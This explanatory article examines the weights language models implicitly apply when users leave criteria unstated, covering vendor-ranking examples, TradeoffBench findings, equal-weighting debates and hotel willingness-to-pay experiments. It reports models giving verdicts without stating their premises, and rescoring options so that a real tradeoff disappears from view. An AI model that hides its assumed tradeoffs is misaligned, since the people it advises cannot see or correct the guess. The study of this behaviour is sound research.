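# The default values language models apply when a request leaves the criteria unstated

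## What a model has to supply when the criteria are missing

People now use language models to choose as well as to write. A purchasing manager pastes in three quotations and types "rank these three vendors". An engineer describes an application and asks which database to build it on. In both cases, the principal (the person or organisation on whose behalf the model chooses or advises) has not said how to compare the options.

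The vendor request omits both the criteria and their weights. The criteria are what the manager wants to compare the vendors on, perhaps cost, safety and speed of delivery, and a model can often guess them from the quotations. The weights are how much each criterion counts against the others in the overall judgement. If the cheapest vendor also has the worst safety record, the model can't tell from the quotations how large a saving would make up for that, because the answer depends on the manager's priorities. To rank the vendors anyway, it has to assume some weights.

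Even a careful manager can leave criteria unstated. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (Buchanan and Foster, 2026) points out that someone who delegates decisions cannot specify preferences in advance for every choice that will come up.

### How weights pick a winner

Decision analysts have a standard way of writing down an overall judgement, the weighted sum:

$$U = w_1x_1 + w_2x_2 + \dots + w_nx_n$$

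Here each x is an option's score on one criterion, each w is the weight of that criterion, and the weights add up to 1. The option with the highest U ranks first. British civil servants use the same formula, and the Government Analysis Function's *An Introductory Guide to Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis (MCDA)* (2024) explains that using it means accepting that good performance on some criteria can compensate for poor performance on others.

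Each of the three vendors has a score out of 10 for cost, safety and speed, where a high score on cost means a low price. The last three columns show the weighted sum under three sets of weights, with the weights in each set listed in that order.

| Vendor | Cost | Safety | Speed | Equal weights | 0.6 / 0.2 / 0.2 | 0.2 / 0.6 / 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | 4 | 6 | 6.3 | **7.4** | 5.4 |
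| B | 5 | 9 | 5 | 6.3 | 5.8 | **7.4** |
| C | 6 | 6 | 9 | **7.0** | 6.6 | 6.6 |

Given the same scores, a manager who weights cost, safety and speed equally should hire C, one who cares mostly about cost should hire A, and one who cares mostly about safety should hire B. A small change in the weights can also change the choice. If safety and speed split the remaining weight evenly, C scores highest when cost carries 45 per cent and A scores highest when it carries 46.

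A companion note for British officials, *Use of Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis in options appraisal of economic cases*, contains a similar reversal. With weights of 25, 50, 10 and 15 per cent on four criteria, one policy option scores 85 and another scores 78.5. When the weights change to 20, 60, 10 and 10 per cent, the first option falls behind, at 82.5 to 83.

Some comparisons need no weights. One option dominates another when it is at least as good on every criterion and better on at least one. No vendor in the table dominates another, since each is the best at something. But a fourth vendor scoring 5, 5 and 5 would lose to C on every count, and a model could safely rank C above it without knowing anything about the manager. (Requests that narrow the weights without fixing them need a more careful test, which the next section sets out.)

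A weight only means something together with the range of scores it applies to. The officials' note gives the example of a family buying a car. If all the cars on the list are about equally safe, safety should count for little in choosing among them, even though it sounds as if it deserves a heavy weight. So a finding that some model "puts 0.3 on safety" is hard to interpret without knowing how much the options differed in safety.

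Not every sensible way of choosing is a weighted sum. The Government Analysis Function warns that the formula holds only when the tradeoff between any two criteria does not depend on the level of a third, and advises practitioners to take notice when somebody answers "it depends". For example, a vendor might score 7, 6 and 6. None of vendors A, B and C dominates it, yet no set of weights makes it the winner. A manager who rejects any vendor with a score below 6 and then takes the cheapest one left would still choose it, but a table of weights would misdescribe that cut-off rule.

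### Default weights

A model's default weights are the weights its choices imply when the principal has stated none. If a model answers the bare vendor request with C, its choice is consistent with equal weights and many other sets of weights, but not with a heavy emphasis on cost or on safety. One choice therefore gives only a range of possible weights, and narrowing that range to approximate numbers takes many choices and some statistics.

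In *Implicit Values Embedded in How Humans and LLMs Complete Subjective Everyday Tasks*, Arunasalam, Celik and colleagues (2025) offered a battery at $12.50 from a retailer that sells its customers' data and at $15 from one that does not. Whoever buys the more expensive battery has treated privacy as worth at least $2.50, but we can't tell from the purchase how much more it might be worth.

*A CAP-like Trilemma for Large Language Models* (Venugopal, 2026) gives a general argument for why a single answer implies weights on the criteria. Suppose a model is asked to choose between two scholarship applicants, one with a grade average of 9.5 and moderate financial need, the other with an average of 8.7 and severe need. Each applicant could be scored as α times grades plus (1 − α) times need, with α between 0 and 1. A high α selects the first applicant and a low α the second, but the request does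 not specify α. Both choices are compatible with the request, so the model has to add a criterion to name one applicant. Calling the two equally deserving also adds a criterion, because it is a claim about α. The model can avoid adding one by refusing, asking the user, or giving a separate answer for each priority, but in Venugopal's terms it then gives up decisiveness.

Venugopal uses "bias" in a very broad sense, for any criterion the model adds without support from the request. The argument is sound but close to true by definition. It establishes that the model added something, but not whether the addition was a good guess at what the principal wanted. Equal default weights might suit most managers well enough but be badly wrong for a hospital buying ventilators.

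In machine learning, "weights" usually means the billions of adjustable numbers that make up a neural network. Here the word describes a pattern in what the model chooses, in the way an economist might say that a shopper values an hour of time at 20 dollars, even if the shopper has never thought of that figure. The network likewise need not contain a number for safety. *When Rubrics Do Not Decide* (Pan, Xia and colleagues, 2026) makes the same qualification about its findings on how models judge between texts, presenting them as a description of outputs and not of any internal weighting mechanism.

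Buchanan and Foster measure a model's preferences more directly than most researchers do. Before a language model produces a word, it computes a score for every candidate in its vocabulary. When the only permitted replies are "A" and "B", the gap between their scores measures how strongly the model leans toward one of them. For models whose internals are public, Buchanan and Foster could read this gap directly, and they used it to study choices between investments with different returns and risks. But each score applies to the reply as a whole and doesn't show how much weight the model gave to return or to risk. They still had to infer that tradeoff, by fitting a formula for risk aversion to the scores across many pairs of investments.

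### Other reasons for an answer

A model may choose vendor B for reasons unrelated to any weight it places on safety, and studies of default weights have to distinguish these choices from ones that reflect such a weight.

A model may be missing a fact. Perhaps nobody told it how safe B is, and it assumed a 9. More information would fix this. *Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents a large set of such problems, including a guessing game. In the game, the clue "it can swim" could describe a shark, a dolphin, a penguin or a turtle, and learning whether the animal has gills, lays eggs and has feathers leaves exactly one. The vendor table has no missing facts, but any of the three vendors could still win, depending on the weights. The British guidance gives scoring and weighting to different people. Subject experts report how each option performs and keep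 their preferences out of it, while the people answerable for the decision supply the weights. A model asked to "rank these three vendors" does both jobs in one reply, so it is easy to mistake an assumed score for a weight.

A word in the request may be ambiguous. In the title of *Who is the richest club in the championship?* (2026), "richest" could refer to a football club's income or its owner's fortune, and "the championship" could be one of several competitions. In the vendor case, "speed" might mean how fast goods arrive or how fast the vendor answers the telephone. Settling the meaning changes the scores, but the model still has to supply the weights. Not all research separates ambiguity from missing preferences in this way. *LHAW* (2026), a study of long tasks with information removed, counts questions about a user's preferences as ambiguity and reserves "underspecification" for missing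 information without which nobody could do the task.

Sometimes no option satisfies a request. *Ask, Relax, or Act?* (Li, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a group of flatmates whose budget and commuting limits rule out every apartment on offer. Learning more about their priorities cannot make any of the apartments acceptable, so one of the limits has to be relaxed.

An **order effect** is a change in the choice caused only by the position in which the options appear. The simplest check is to ask again with the options swapped, which should not change a choice that comes from a default weight. Pan and colleagues did this with pairs of responses that a model had to compare on five criteria, where each response was better on at least one. One small model, GLM-4-9B, chose the same position both times in 766 of 1,345 pairs, and so changed which response it preferred. It chose the same response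 both times in only 176. In each of the remaining pairs, at least one of its two answers named no winner.

In practice the two mix. Buchanan and Foster tested twelve models and found that moving an option within the list could change the value a model attached to it, though the ranking of the options mostly held. The effect became visible when a model valued options almost equally. In the vendor table, position would matter little to a model that gives cost a weight of 0.6, because A then leads by 0.8 of a point. At a weight of 0.45, C leads A by less than 0.03, and a slight preference for the first vendor listed could decide the contract. Arunasalam and colleagues saw both at once. Reordering the options shifted the choices of all six models they tested, and none of the orders they tried brought those choices into line with people's.

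### Choosing for someone else

A default weight also differs from a preference the model may have of its own. *AI Revealed Preferences* (2026) reports an experiment in which 20 language models had to choose between tasks and then carry them out. The models tended to avoid tedium, choosing shorter tasks when the work was tedious, such as alphabetising a list, than when it was creative. However this tendency is interpreted, it concerns what the model does with its own effort. A model could avoid alphabetising and still correctly advise a publisher to put an index in alphabetical order.

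The wording of an experiment can blur the difference between what a model prefers and how it weighs criteria for someone else. Buchanan and Foster illustrate their method with a choice between a portfolio that returns 5 per cent with low risk and one that returns 12 per cent with higher risk, and ask the respondent to pick the one "you prefer". Asking which portfolio a retired client should hold would be a question about weights applied for a principal. The two answers may well agree, but that needs testing. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) gives some reason to doubt how far a measured preference carries over into other behaviour. It reports a gap between how models rank outcomes and what they do when one of those outcomes depends on their work. For the manager with three vendors, the weighting in the advice is what matters, whether or not the model has any stake in it.

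### One model, many principals

Human advisers have default weights too. A procurement consultant who has lived through a factory fire will lean towards safety, and one trained in a start-up may lean towards speed. When clients consult different advisers, these leanings partly cancel out across the market. They cancel out far less when the clients all consult the same model. More than one billion people use ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI*.

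The battery experiment suggests that models can narrow the range of choices people would make for themselves. Of the 100 Americans whom Arunasalam and colleagues recruited, 70 per cent paid extra to buy from the retailer that protects privacy. The six models, all from 2024 or earlier, faced the same choice 100 times each and paid extra every time. The 30 per cent of people who preferred to keep their 2.50 dollars would have had to tell the model so.

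How much harm this does is disputed. When many buyers share a model's leaning, they also share its mistakes, and their combined choices can move a market. *When Shippers Become Algorithms* (2026) examines a freight market in which language models pick the carriers, and prices, capacities and ratings respond to their choices. The models converged on the same carriers from the first day. Whether this concentration lasted depended on the market's rules, not on which models took part.

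Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, are sceptical of the more alarming claims. They note that if the number of jobs is fixed, the same number of people end up without one whether all employers rank applicants with one algorithm or each uses its own, since the runner-up at one firm can still be hired by the next. They find more merit in the objection that a single algorithm loses the benefit of many independent judgements and is slow to try out unfamiliar candidates. But they also argue that a fault in one shared system is easier to find and correct than faults scattered across dozens. Default weights in a widely used model have the same advantage. Nobody could audit the private leanings of every procurement consultant in a country, but anyone with access to the model can give it the three vendors a thousand times, vary the scores, and see which one it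 picks.

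## When the stated criteria do not decide, and the model picks a winner

Some requests limit the weights on the criteria without giving exact values. The manager with three vendors might add that every criterion counts for something, or that cost matters more to her than safety. Pan and colleagues set out an arithmetic test of whether such a remark is enough to choose between two vendors, and then examined what models do when the test yields no winner.

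### When a request supports a winner

Vendor A scores 4 points more than vendor B on cost, 5 points fewer on safety and 1 point more on speed. In the weighted sum, A's lead over B is therefore

$$L = 4w_{\text{cost}} - 5w_{\text{safety}} + w_{\text{speed}}$$

The value of L depends on the weights, which the manager has not given. So Pan and colleagues take every set of weights that the request allows and work out the lowest and highest values L can reach. If even the lowest is above zero, A wins whatever the exact weights are, and the request supports A. If even the highest is below zero, it supports B. With W for the allowed sets of weights:

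$$\min_{w \in W} L > 0 \;\Rightarrow\; \text{A wins} \qquad\qquad \max_{w \in W} L < 0 \;\Rightarrow\; \text{B wins}$$

When the range runs from a negative number to a positive one, the comparison is underdetermined: its winner changes with weights that the request allows. (A range that stops exactly at zero gives no winner either, because some allowed weights then produce a tie.)

Suppose the manager has said that all three criteria count, and the model takes this to mean a weight of at least 0.1 each. A does best when cost has its maximum weight of 0.8, which gives A a lead of 3.2 − 0.5 + 0.1 = 2.8. It does worst when safety has a weight of 0.8, which makes its lead 0.4 − 4.0 + 0.1 = −3.5. Either option can therefore win, so the request does not determine which is better. Checking these extreme cases is enough because a weighted sum reaches its highest and lowest values at the corners of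 the allowed region. With more criteria, a standard optimisation method called linear programming can find those values.

Now the manager adds that cost counts at least twice as much as safety. A's lead over B then runs from 1.0 to 2.8, so A beats B whatever the exact weights are. C also beats B, by 0.1 to 2.7. But A's lead over C runs from −1.7 to 1.9. A model with this information can rule out B but has no basis for choosing between A and C. If the manager also said that cost makes up at least half of her judgement, A would beat both B and C.

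At the other extreme, the principal may say only that each criterion has some weight, however small. A single disadvantage can then prevent an option from winning, because the weight on that criterion could be close to 1. An option wins only if it dominates the others, which Pan and colleagues call the strict Pareto rule. Under this rule, a vendor scoring 9, 9 and 5 would not win against one scoring 1, 1 and 6. A minimum weight of 0.1 on each criterion would make the first vendor the winner, so even a modest minimum is a substantive claim about the principal's priorities.

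People who agree on every criterion can still disagree about the winner. In MultiPref, a collection of human judgements on pairs of chatbot answers, four people compared each pair on helpfulness, truthfulness and harmlessness and also gave an overall preference. Pan and colleagues picked out 23 pairs in which all four raters agreed which answer was better on each criterion, but different criteria favoured different answers. In seven of those pairs, some raters preferred one answer overall and others preferred the other. This did not happen in any of another 50 pairs where the raters agreed on every criterion and the criteria did not conflict.

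The test is a weighted sum, so it cannot represent cut-offs. A manager who weights cost twice as heavily as safety may still refuse any vendor that scores below 5 on safety. A scores 4, but the test would still support choosing it over B. These vetoes, and rules like "compare on safety first and look at cost only to break ties", have to be stated and applied separately.

A strict verdict names one winner, with no tie or deferral. Silent completion is a strict verdict given on an underdetermined comparison without stating the tradeoff it relies on. For such a comparison, "Choose A" is silent completion, whereas "Choose A, assuming price matters most to you" is a strict verdict with a stated premise.

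### TradeoffBench

Pan and colleagues built a set of comparisons called TradeoffBench to measure how often this happens. It tests models in the common role of judge, grading other models' answers against a list of criteria. The tasks are elementary sums, odd-or-even questions, number sequences, unit conversions and size comparisons. Each answer passes or fails on five criteria: correctness, completeness, format, brevity and the use of a required word. A program can check all five, so the scores are not in dispute.

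One task is to state whether 66 or 11 is larger. Both answers give 66 in the right format and include the required word. The first includes both required supporting facts but adds filler and exceeds the nine-word limit. The second is short enough but leaves out one of the facts. The criteria do not rank completeness against brevity, so they do not determine which answer is better overall.

Four answers to each of 700 tasks give 4,200 pairs. One answer dominates in 2,566 pairs, the two answers tie on every criterion in 289, and the criteria conflict in the remaining 1,345.

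Pan and colleagues first asked six small and medium-sized open-weight models which answer was better overall, and allowed them to call a tie. They report the results for 849 conflicts that would stay unresolved even if correctness counted at least as much as completeness, and completeness at least as much as anything else. The models named a winner in 97 to 100 per cent of them. The prompt allowed no explanation, so the models could not state a premise, and "tie" is not a natural way to say "it depends". Still, the figures show that models rarely withhold a verdict when simply asked which answer is better.

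The main experiment ruled out these explanations. Instead of the two answers, the models saw a list of which answer was better on each of the five criteria, without the criteria's names. The prompt explained the strict Pareto rule in full, provided separate labels for "equal" and "underdetermined", and forbade the models to infer weights, priorities or a majority rule. All six models correctly judged all 2,855 pairs without a conflict, but they did much worse on the 1,345 conflicts, where the only correct label was "underdetermined".

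| Model | Conflicts in which it named a winner | Share of 1,345 | Same winner in both orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-Small-24B | 119 | 8.9% | 0 |
| EXAONE-4.0-32B | 140 | 10.4% | 102 |
| OLMo-Hybrid-7B | 237 | 17.6% | 62 |
| Phi-4-14B | 301 | 22.4% | 165 |
| Qwen3-8B | 345 | 25.7% | 72 |
| GLM-4-9B | 1,091 | 81.1% | 176 |

The models' perfect scores elsewhere rule out the possibility that they could not read the list. But how often they name a winner depends heavily on layout. In a later run with different settings, Qwen3-8B named a winner in 79 per cent of conflicts when the list used verbal labels and in 8 per cent when the same information was in a table.

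Models also tend to pick a side in fact-checking. *Cherry-pick Override* (2026) reports that model judges too rarely give the verdict that the evidence conflicts. The paper's prompt lists four conditions for giving that verdict, and all three of the prompt's worked examples end in it.

### Counting criteria as a default

The last column of the table counts only the choices that stayed the same when the two answers swapped places, which excludes order effects. In all 577 of these choices, across five models, the model picked the answer that was better on more criteria. This is the majority rule that the prompt banned.

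Other simple rules fit less well. Always following one particular position in the list would explain at most 441 of the 577 choices. In the 518 conflicts where the count was tied, no model chose the same answer in both orders. When a model did name a winner in those conflicts, it always chose the answer shown first.

Mistral-Small-24B combined the two tendencies. It named a winner only when the answer that more criteria favoured also came first, and even then in fewer than a third of cases. All its choices followed the majority of criteria, but none appears in the last column because it named a different set of winners after the swap.

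Counting criteria gives the same result as weighting them equally when every criterion is pass or fail, but the two can differ when scores are graded. Vendor A beats B on cost and speed and loses on safety, so a count favours A by two to one. B's lead on safety is large enough that equal weights produce a tie at 6.3. Counting also depends on how the manager divides up the list. If she writes "delivery time" and "response time" instead of "speed", speed counts twice.

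The criteria allow many sets of weights besides equal ones. In nine of the conflicts, the five models that made any consistent choices all picked the same answer, and each time that answer was ahead on four criteria and behind on one. Equal weights put it ahead by 0.6, but a weight of 0.6 on the opposing criterion and 0.1 on each of the others would put it behind by 0.2.

Since the lists had no names on them, the models had little besides the count to base a choice on. The 577 choices therefore show the default a model applies when nothing distinguishes one criterion from another, not how it would weigh cost against safety.

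### What better reasoning changes

Many current models can write out intermediate reasoning before answering, and this nearly eliminates violations of a stated rule. Pan and colleagues tested three such models on all 243 possible combinations of five criteria, 180 of which are conflicts. Three layouts, both orders and three repetitions gave 9,720 judgements on conflicts. With reasoning switched on, the models broke the rule in two of them. They also judged all 3,402 cases without a conflict correctly, which shows that they were not answering "underdetermined" every time. In one failure, Qwen3-8B missed an entry in the list. In the other, EXAONE-4.0-32B wrote that the criteria split four to one but still returned the majority's choice.

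Few managers state the strict Pareto rule when they ask for a ranking. In a test closer to ordinary use, OpenAI's GPT-6.1-sol judged the full text of 200 conflicting pairs in both orders, under two sets of instructions. When the prompt stated the rule, the model named no winner in any of the 400 cases. The other instructions asked it to compare the answers on each criterion and then give an overall assessment, and still allowed it to answer "underdetermined" and to explain its answer. Under these instructions it named a winner in 176 cases (44 per cent), even though its own comparison showed a conflict in all 400.

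The model stated no premise in 119 of the 176 verdicts. Of these, 52 contained no prose, 46 described how the answers compared without saying why one comparison outweighed another, and 21 only declared an overall preference. Pan and colleagues counted any reason that tied the choice to a criterion as a premise, even if it included no numbers. By this lenient standard, the model stated a premise in 52 verdicts, most often that one answer won on more criteria, and five were ambiguous. Part of the gap between the two conditions may come from the output format, because the prompt with the rule asked for only a label.

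Even though the criteria here were named, GPT-6.1-sol still chose the answer that led on more of them. It did so in all 166 verdicts where one answer had such a lead. It also named a winner more often as the lead grew, from 8 of 148 cases with one criterion on each side to 103 of 156 that split two to one and 23 of 24 that split four to one.

More reasoning could not have derived these 176 verdicts from the criteria, just as it could not determine x from x + y = 10 alone. A capable model can detect that the weights are missing and report this in its answer. It can also guess the weights from context, but the principal can correct the guess only if the answer includes it.

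These results come from grading tasks, and nobody has much at stake in whether an answer about 66 and 11 is short or complete. Pan and colleagues also chose the mix of comparisons themselves, so the rates do not indicate how often silent completion happens in everyday use. The results differed when they tested real chatbot answers, using the MultiPref pairs on which four raters agreed and again leaving the tradeoff open. GPT-6.1-sol found a conflict in 37 cases and named a winner in 36 of them, a far higher proportion than on the arithmetic tasks, but it stated a premise in 29 and was clearly silent in only six. People who ask for advice usually get a paragraph rather than a label, so strict verdicts may be more common in advice than in grading, and silence less common.

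A tradeoff can also disappear in the scores a model assigns. In a test on real text, Pan and colleagues put the strict Pareto rule back into the prompt for the 23 pairs in which the raters had unanimously found a conflict. GPT-6.1-sol still named a winner in 16 of 45 valid answers, and three smaller reasoning models did so in more than half of theirs. None of them broke the rule, because they had scored each pair so that one answer was at least as good as the other on every criterion. A purchasing model could do the same by underrating B's safety record. If it gave B a 4 on safety, the same as A, it would truthfully report that A dominates on its scores, and the manager would never learn that there was a tradeoff.

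### Stating the missing weights, and what it costs

Pan and colleagues propose separating the calculation from the judgement. Software first works out which winners the request supports. If an application needs a winner where the request doesn't decide one, someone adds an explicit premise about the weights, and the software records it and runs the calculation again. How well the new verdicts match what people want then has to be measured.

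The measurement used HUMAINE, a collection of human comparisons between chatbots on four criteria: task performance, communication style, fluidity of interaction, and trust and safety. Raters also chose an overall winner. The strict Pareto rule decided 78.0 per cent of the 30,425 comparisons. Where the rule produced a winner and the rater had an overall preference, the rater preferred the other chatbot 0.9 per cent of the time.

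The added premise was that every weight lies between 0.2 and 0.4, so no criterion counts more than twice as much as another. This settles any three-to-one conflict, because the three criteria together hold at least 0.6 of the weight and the fourth holds at most 0.4. It does not settle a two-to-one conflict with the fourth criterion tied, because each side could hold 0.4 of the weight. The premise decided 756 more comparisons and raised coverage to 80.5 per cent. In the newly decided cases, the disagreement rate was 3.9 per cent, more than four times the rate for dominance.

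A premise can also protect a particular criterion. In a second version, Pan and colleagues let the weight on trust and safety go as high as 0.55. A three-to-one majority against trust and safety then no longer settles the comparison, because the other three criteria may together weigh only 0.45. This left 238 of the 756 comparisons undecided. Their counts imply that the majority's choice was wrong in about 6 per cent of the undecided cases that had an overall preference, compared with about 3 per cent of the cases the second version still decided.

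Many people would struggle to put bounds on their own weights, but the bounds can be inferred from a few choices. If the manager says she would take A over B, then four times the weight of cost plus the weight of speed must exceed five times the weight of safety, which rules out every set of weights that breaks this inequality. Greco, Mousseau and Słowiński (2008) developed this approach in *Ordinal regression revisited*, and Pan and colleagues based their test on it. Each further choice between options where neither dominates should give more comparisons a definite answer. Greco and colleagues point out that the method can also detect when no weighted sum fits what a person has said.

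Pan and colleagues used up to four earlier choices from each of 80 MultiPref raters to narrow that rater's weights. The gain was modest: this settled 110 further comparisons out of 4,847, or 2.3 percentage points. Of the 106 in which the rater had an overall preference, 16 came out wrong, an error rate of 15 per cent, against 0.7 per cent for strict Pareto. For two raters, no set of weights fitted all their choices. Using up to eight choices per rater gave slightly worse results, with no weights fitting four of the raters and only 98 further comparisons settled. People are not perfectly consistent, and a few of their choices can rule out the weights that would have predicted the next one.

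Using another person's scores produces much higher error rates than these. On 2,707 MultiPref comparisons, strict Pareto contradicted a rater's overall preference 16 times when it used that rater's own scores, and 780 times (28.8 per cent) when it used the average scores of the other three raters. Using one other rater's scores gave about the same result. Helpfulness is more a matter of opinion than a vendor's price, so the effect in purchasing is probably smaller for some criteria. But a manager could state her weights exactly and still get the wrong vendor if the model uses a different definition of "safe" from hers.

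### The case for equal weights

Equal weighting had a serious defence long before language models. In *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*, Robyn Dawes (1979) examined weighted sums whose weights had not been optimised, including sums with equal weights. For psychology graduate students at the University of Oregon, the admissions committee's ratings correlated at 0.19 with the faculty's later ratings of the students. An equally weighted sum of test score, undergraduate grades and the selectivity of the student's college correlated at 0.48 with those later ratings, compared with 0.38 for weights fitted to part of the data and tested on the rest. In four other studies that Dawes reviews, equal weights also did better than the average human judge.

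The exact weights often matter little. If two criteria are uncorrelated, a sum that counts the first one double and a sum that counts the second one double still have a correlation of 0.8. A good choice depends mostly on using the right criteria and knowing whether a higher or lower score is better on each. This holds only if the scores are on comparable scales and the criteria are not negatively correlated across the options.

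McClelland (1978), in *Equal versus Differential Weighting for Multiattribute Decisions*, argued that real choices usually break the second condition. Picking one option out of several differs from predicting how a hundred students will do, because people can easily reject any option that another one dominates. Among the options left, one that is better on one criterion is worse on another, as when commuters compare walking, the bus and a car on price and travel time. The defence of equal weights therefore applies least to underdetermined comparisons.

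Dawes and McClelland both discuss the Denver police's search for a new bullet in the 1970s. The police wanted one that would stop an attacker more reliably, and opponents feared worse injuries. Because the policymakers could not agree on weights, two researchers suggested equal ones. The resulting bullet had more stopping power than the existing ammunition and was less likely to injure, and all sides accepted it. Dawes counts this as a success for equal weights. A footnote in his article adds that only eight bullets were undominated and that any weighting would have picked one of them.

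McClelland reanalysed the data on 80 bullets, using stopping power and severity of injury as the two criteria, and found that only three could rank first, whatever the weights. Equal weights select the middle one of the three. For someone who puts a weight of 0.7 on stopping power, that bullet delivers only 65 per cent of the value of the best choice. So equal weights produced an improvement on the old bullet and a compromise everyone could accept, but not necessarily the bullet a particular principal would have wanted.

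*Differential Weighting in Multi-Attribute Utility Measurement* (Newman, 1976) provides a second test, reanalysing the Automobile Club of Southern California's ratings of 24 cars on 11 criteria. Under the club's own weights, the Volvo 164E came first and the BMW 530i joint eighth. With equal weights, the BMW came first. McClelland calculates the loss at 13 per cent of the best car's value. When two criteria trade off steeply, equal weights can do worse than ignoring the less important one. Hogarth and Karelaia likewise derive that whether a single predictor beats several depends on how unequal the predictors are and how they correlate.

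The majority rule does better on the HUMAINE data. One policy that Pan and colleagues tried there weighted the criteria equally, so it decided every conflict in which more criteria favoured one side. By subtraction from their totals, it contradicted the rater's overall preference in 291 of 2,725 such conflicts, or about 11 per cent. Counting criteria is therefore a fair way to guess what people prefer in a chatbot, though its error rate is about twelve times that of dominance. Chatbot criteria also tend to agree with one another, since one answer dominated in most of the comparisons. Cost and safety are less likely to favour the same option.

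McClelland found that losses are usually small once the criteria are in the right order of importance, even if the weights are rough. The Volvo came first under weights based only on the auto club's ranking of its criteria. More detail can still help. In some of the conditions simulated in *Attribute weighting methods and decision quality in the presence of response error*, judgements about the ratios between weights led to better decisions than rankings did. If the manager says that cost comes first, speed second and safety last, the corresponding weights are 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6, and vendor A narrowly beats C, by 7.2 to 7.0. Her ranking would also allow weights of 0.45, 0.45 and 0.1, under which C wins. Recommending A on this basis is a reasonable guess, but the model still has to tell her how it turned her ranking into numbers.

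## How to measure the weights a model uses

When a manager doesn't state her priorities, we can work backwards from a model's choices to the weights it used. Marketing researchers have long done this with shoppers, using conjoint analysis. *Your Reviews Replicate You* (2026) explains that this method treats a product as a bundle of attributes and assumes that a buyer picks the bundle whose attributes add up to the most value.

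### From answers to weights

The options need attributes that vary independently. Suppose every safe vendor on a list is also expensive. A model that keeps picking those vendors may be giving weight to safety, or it may be treating a high price as a sign of quality, and researchers can't determine which from that list, however many choices they collect. A factorial design lets them isolate the effect of each attribute by including every combination of attribute levels. With three attributes at two levels each (cheap or expensive, safe or unsafe, fast or slow), there are eight possible vendors, and half of the safe ones are cheap.

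The researchers then ask the model to judge these vendors without telling it what matters. They ask each question in a new conversation so that earlier answers can't influence later ones.

The simplest version asks for scores. The model rates each vendor out of 100, and a linear regression finds the formula that best reproduces the ratings:

$$S = a + b_{\text{safe}}\,\text{safe} + b_{\text{fast}}\,\text{fast} - b_{\text{price}}\,\text{price}$$

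Here "safe" is 1 for a safe vendor and 0 for an unsafe one, "fast" works the same way, and the price is in thousands of dollars. With the eight vendors above, the coefficient for safety is the average rating of the four safe vendors minus the average rating of the four unsafe ones. If safety adds 20 points and each extra $1,000 subtracts 5, the model rates a safe vendor the same as an unsafe one that costs $4,000 less.

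Conjoint analysis began with ratings like these. But the number of possible products grows exponentially with the number of attributes, and *Your Reviews Replicate You* notes that people's answers became less reliable as the surveys went on. A model can rate hundreds of vendors in separate conversations. Its ratings may still be too coarse to show small differences between vendors, for example if it gives nearly all of them an 80.

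Asking for choices avoids the rating scale. The model sees two vendors, picks one, and later sees the same pair in the opposite order. A logit model then links the attributes to the probability of each choice:

$$P(\text{A}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(V_A - V_B + c)}} \qquad V = \beta_{\text{safe}}\,\text{safe} + \beta_{\text{fast}}\,\text{fast} - \beta_{\text{price}}\,\text{price}$$

V is the value of a vendor, and c measures any tendency to pick whichever option comes first. If c is zero, the model picks each vendor half the time when their values are equal. It picks the higher-valued vendor 73 per cent of the time when the values differ by 1, and 95 per cent of the time when they differ by 3. The coefficients are estimated by finding the ones that make the observed choices most probable.

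The coefficients depend on both the model's priorities and how predictable its choices are. If its choices become more predictable while its priorities stay the same, all the coefficients grow in proportion, so the ratios between them don't change. Dividing an attribute's coefficient by the price coefficient gives the **willingness to pay**, the extra price at which a chooser is indifferent between having and lacking the attribute. Similar experiments have covered hiring freelancers and shopping online, but hotel rooms make a good worked example because there are human figures for the same attributes.

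### The hotel study

*Determining guests' willingness to pay for hotel room attributes* (Masiero, Heo and Pan, 2015) reports a choice experiment with guests of a Hong Kong hotel. *Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?* (Reusens, Goethals and colleagues, 2026) presents language models with choices between rooms described by the same attributes. Each room had a view of the city or the harbour, was on the 10th, 18th or 26th floor, and cost HK$1,600, 2,000, 2,400, 2,800 or 3,200 a night. Four extras were each either included or not: access to the hotel club, wine and beer in the free minibar, a smartphone for the guest, and free cancellation. These attributes make 480 possible rooms, which Reusens and colleagues paired at random, using each room once, to get 240 dilemmas.

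The prompt described an assistant whose user relies on it to make all decisions. It gave no information about the user's budget or tastes and required a one-letter answer. The main results cover Llama 3.3 70B, GPT-4o and Gemini 3.1 Pro, with the randomness of their answers set to the minimum.

Before fitting the logit model, Reusens and colleagues put all attributes on a common scale by dividing each by its standard deviation, σ. To get back to Hong Kong dollars, they had to reverse this:

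$$\text{WTP}_k = \frac{\beta_k}{|\beta_{\text{price}}|} \times \frac{\sigma_{\text{price}}}{\sigma_k}$$

For GPT-4o, the coefficient was 3.72 for club access and −3.12 for price. The five prices have a standard deviation of 565.7, and an attribute that half the rooms have has a standard deviation of 0.5. GPT-4o's willingness to pay for club access was therefore

$$\frac{3.72}{3.12} \times \frac{565.7}{0.5} \approx \text{HK\$}1{,}349$$

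The hotel guests' figure was HK$437. Gemini's coefficient for club access was 9.94, much larger than GPT-4o's, but its price coefficient was −13.25, so its implied willingness to pay was only HK$849.

In the table, the first figure in each cell comes from the original order of the rooms and the second from the swapped order. All amounts are in Hong Kong dollars.

| Attribute | Llama 3.3 70B | GPT-4o | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Hotel guests |
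|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harbour view | 511 / 193 | 116 / 365 | 264 / 241 | 771 |
| Each floor higher | 8 / 28 | 11 / 4 | 11 / 11 | 22 |
| Club access | 1,874 / 1,529 | 1,349 / 1,473 | 849 / 725 | 437 |
| Wine and beer in the minibar | 325 / 517 | 304 / 211 | 165 / 157 | 226 |
| Smartphone | 1,287 / 1,259 | 377 / 378 | 128 / 190 | 164 |
| Free cancellation | 1,616 / 1,234 | 712 / 747 | 439 / 403 | 122 |

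All three models valued the club and free cancellation much more than the guests did, and the harbour view much less. They also differed a lot from each other. Llama's willingness to pay for the smartphone was at least six times Gemini's.

The figures for the club and cancellation changed fairly little after the swap, but GPT-4o's figure for the view tripled. The same arithmetic gives a price for an option's position. Llama's coefficients imply that being listed first was worth about HK$957, or HK$662 in the swapped order, which is more than the harbour view was worth. For Gemini, the first position was worth HK$103 and HK$153. For GPT-4o, the second position was worth slightly more than the first, by HK$22 and HK$133.

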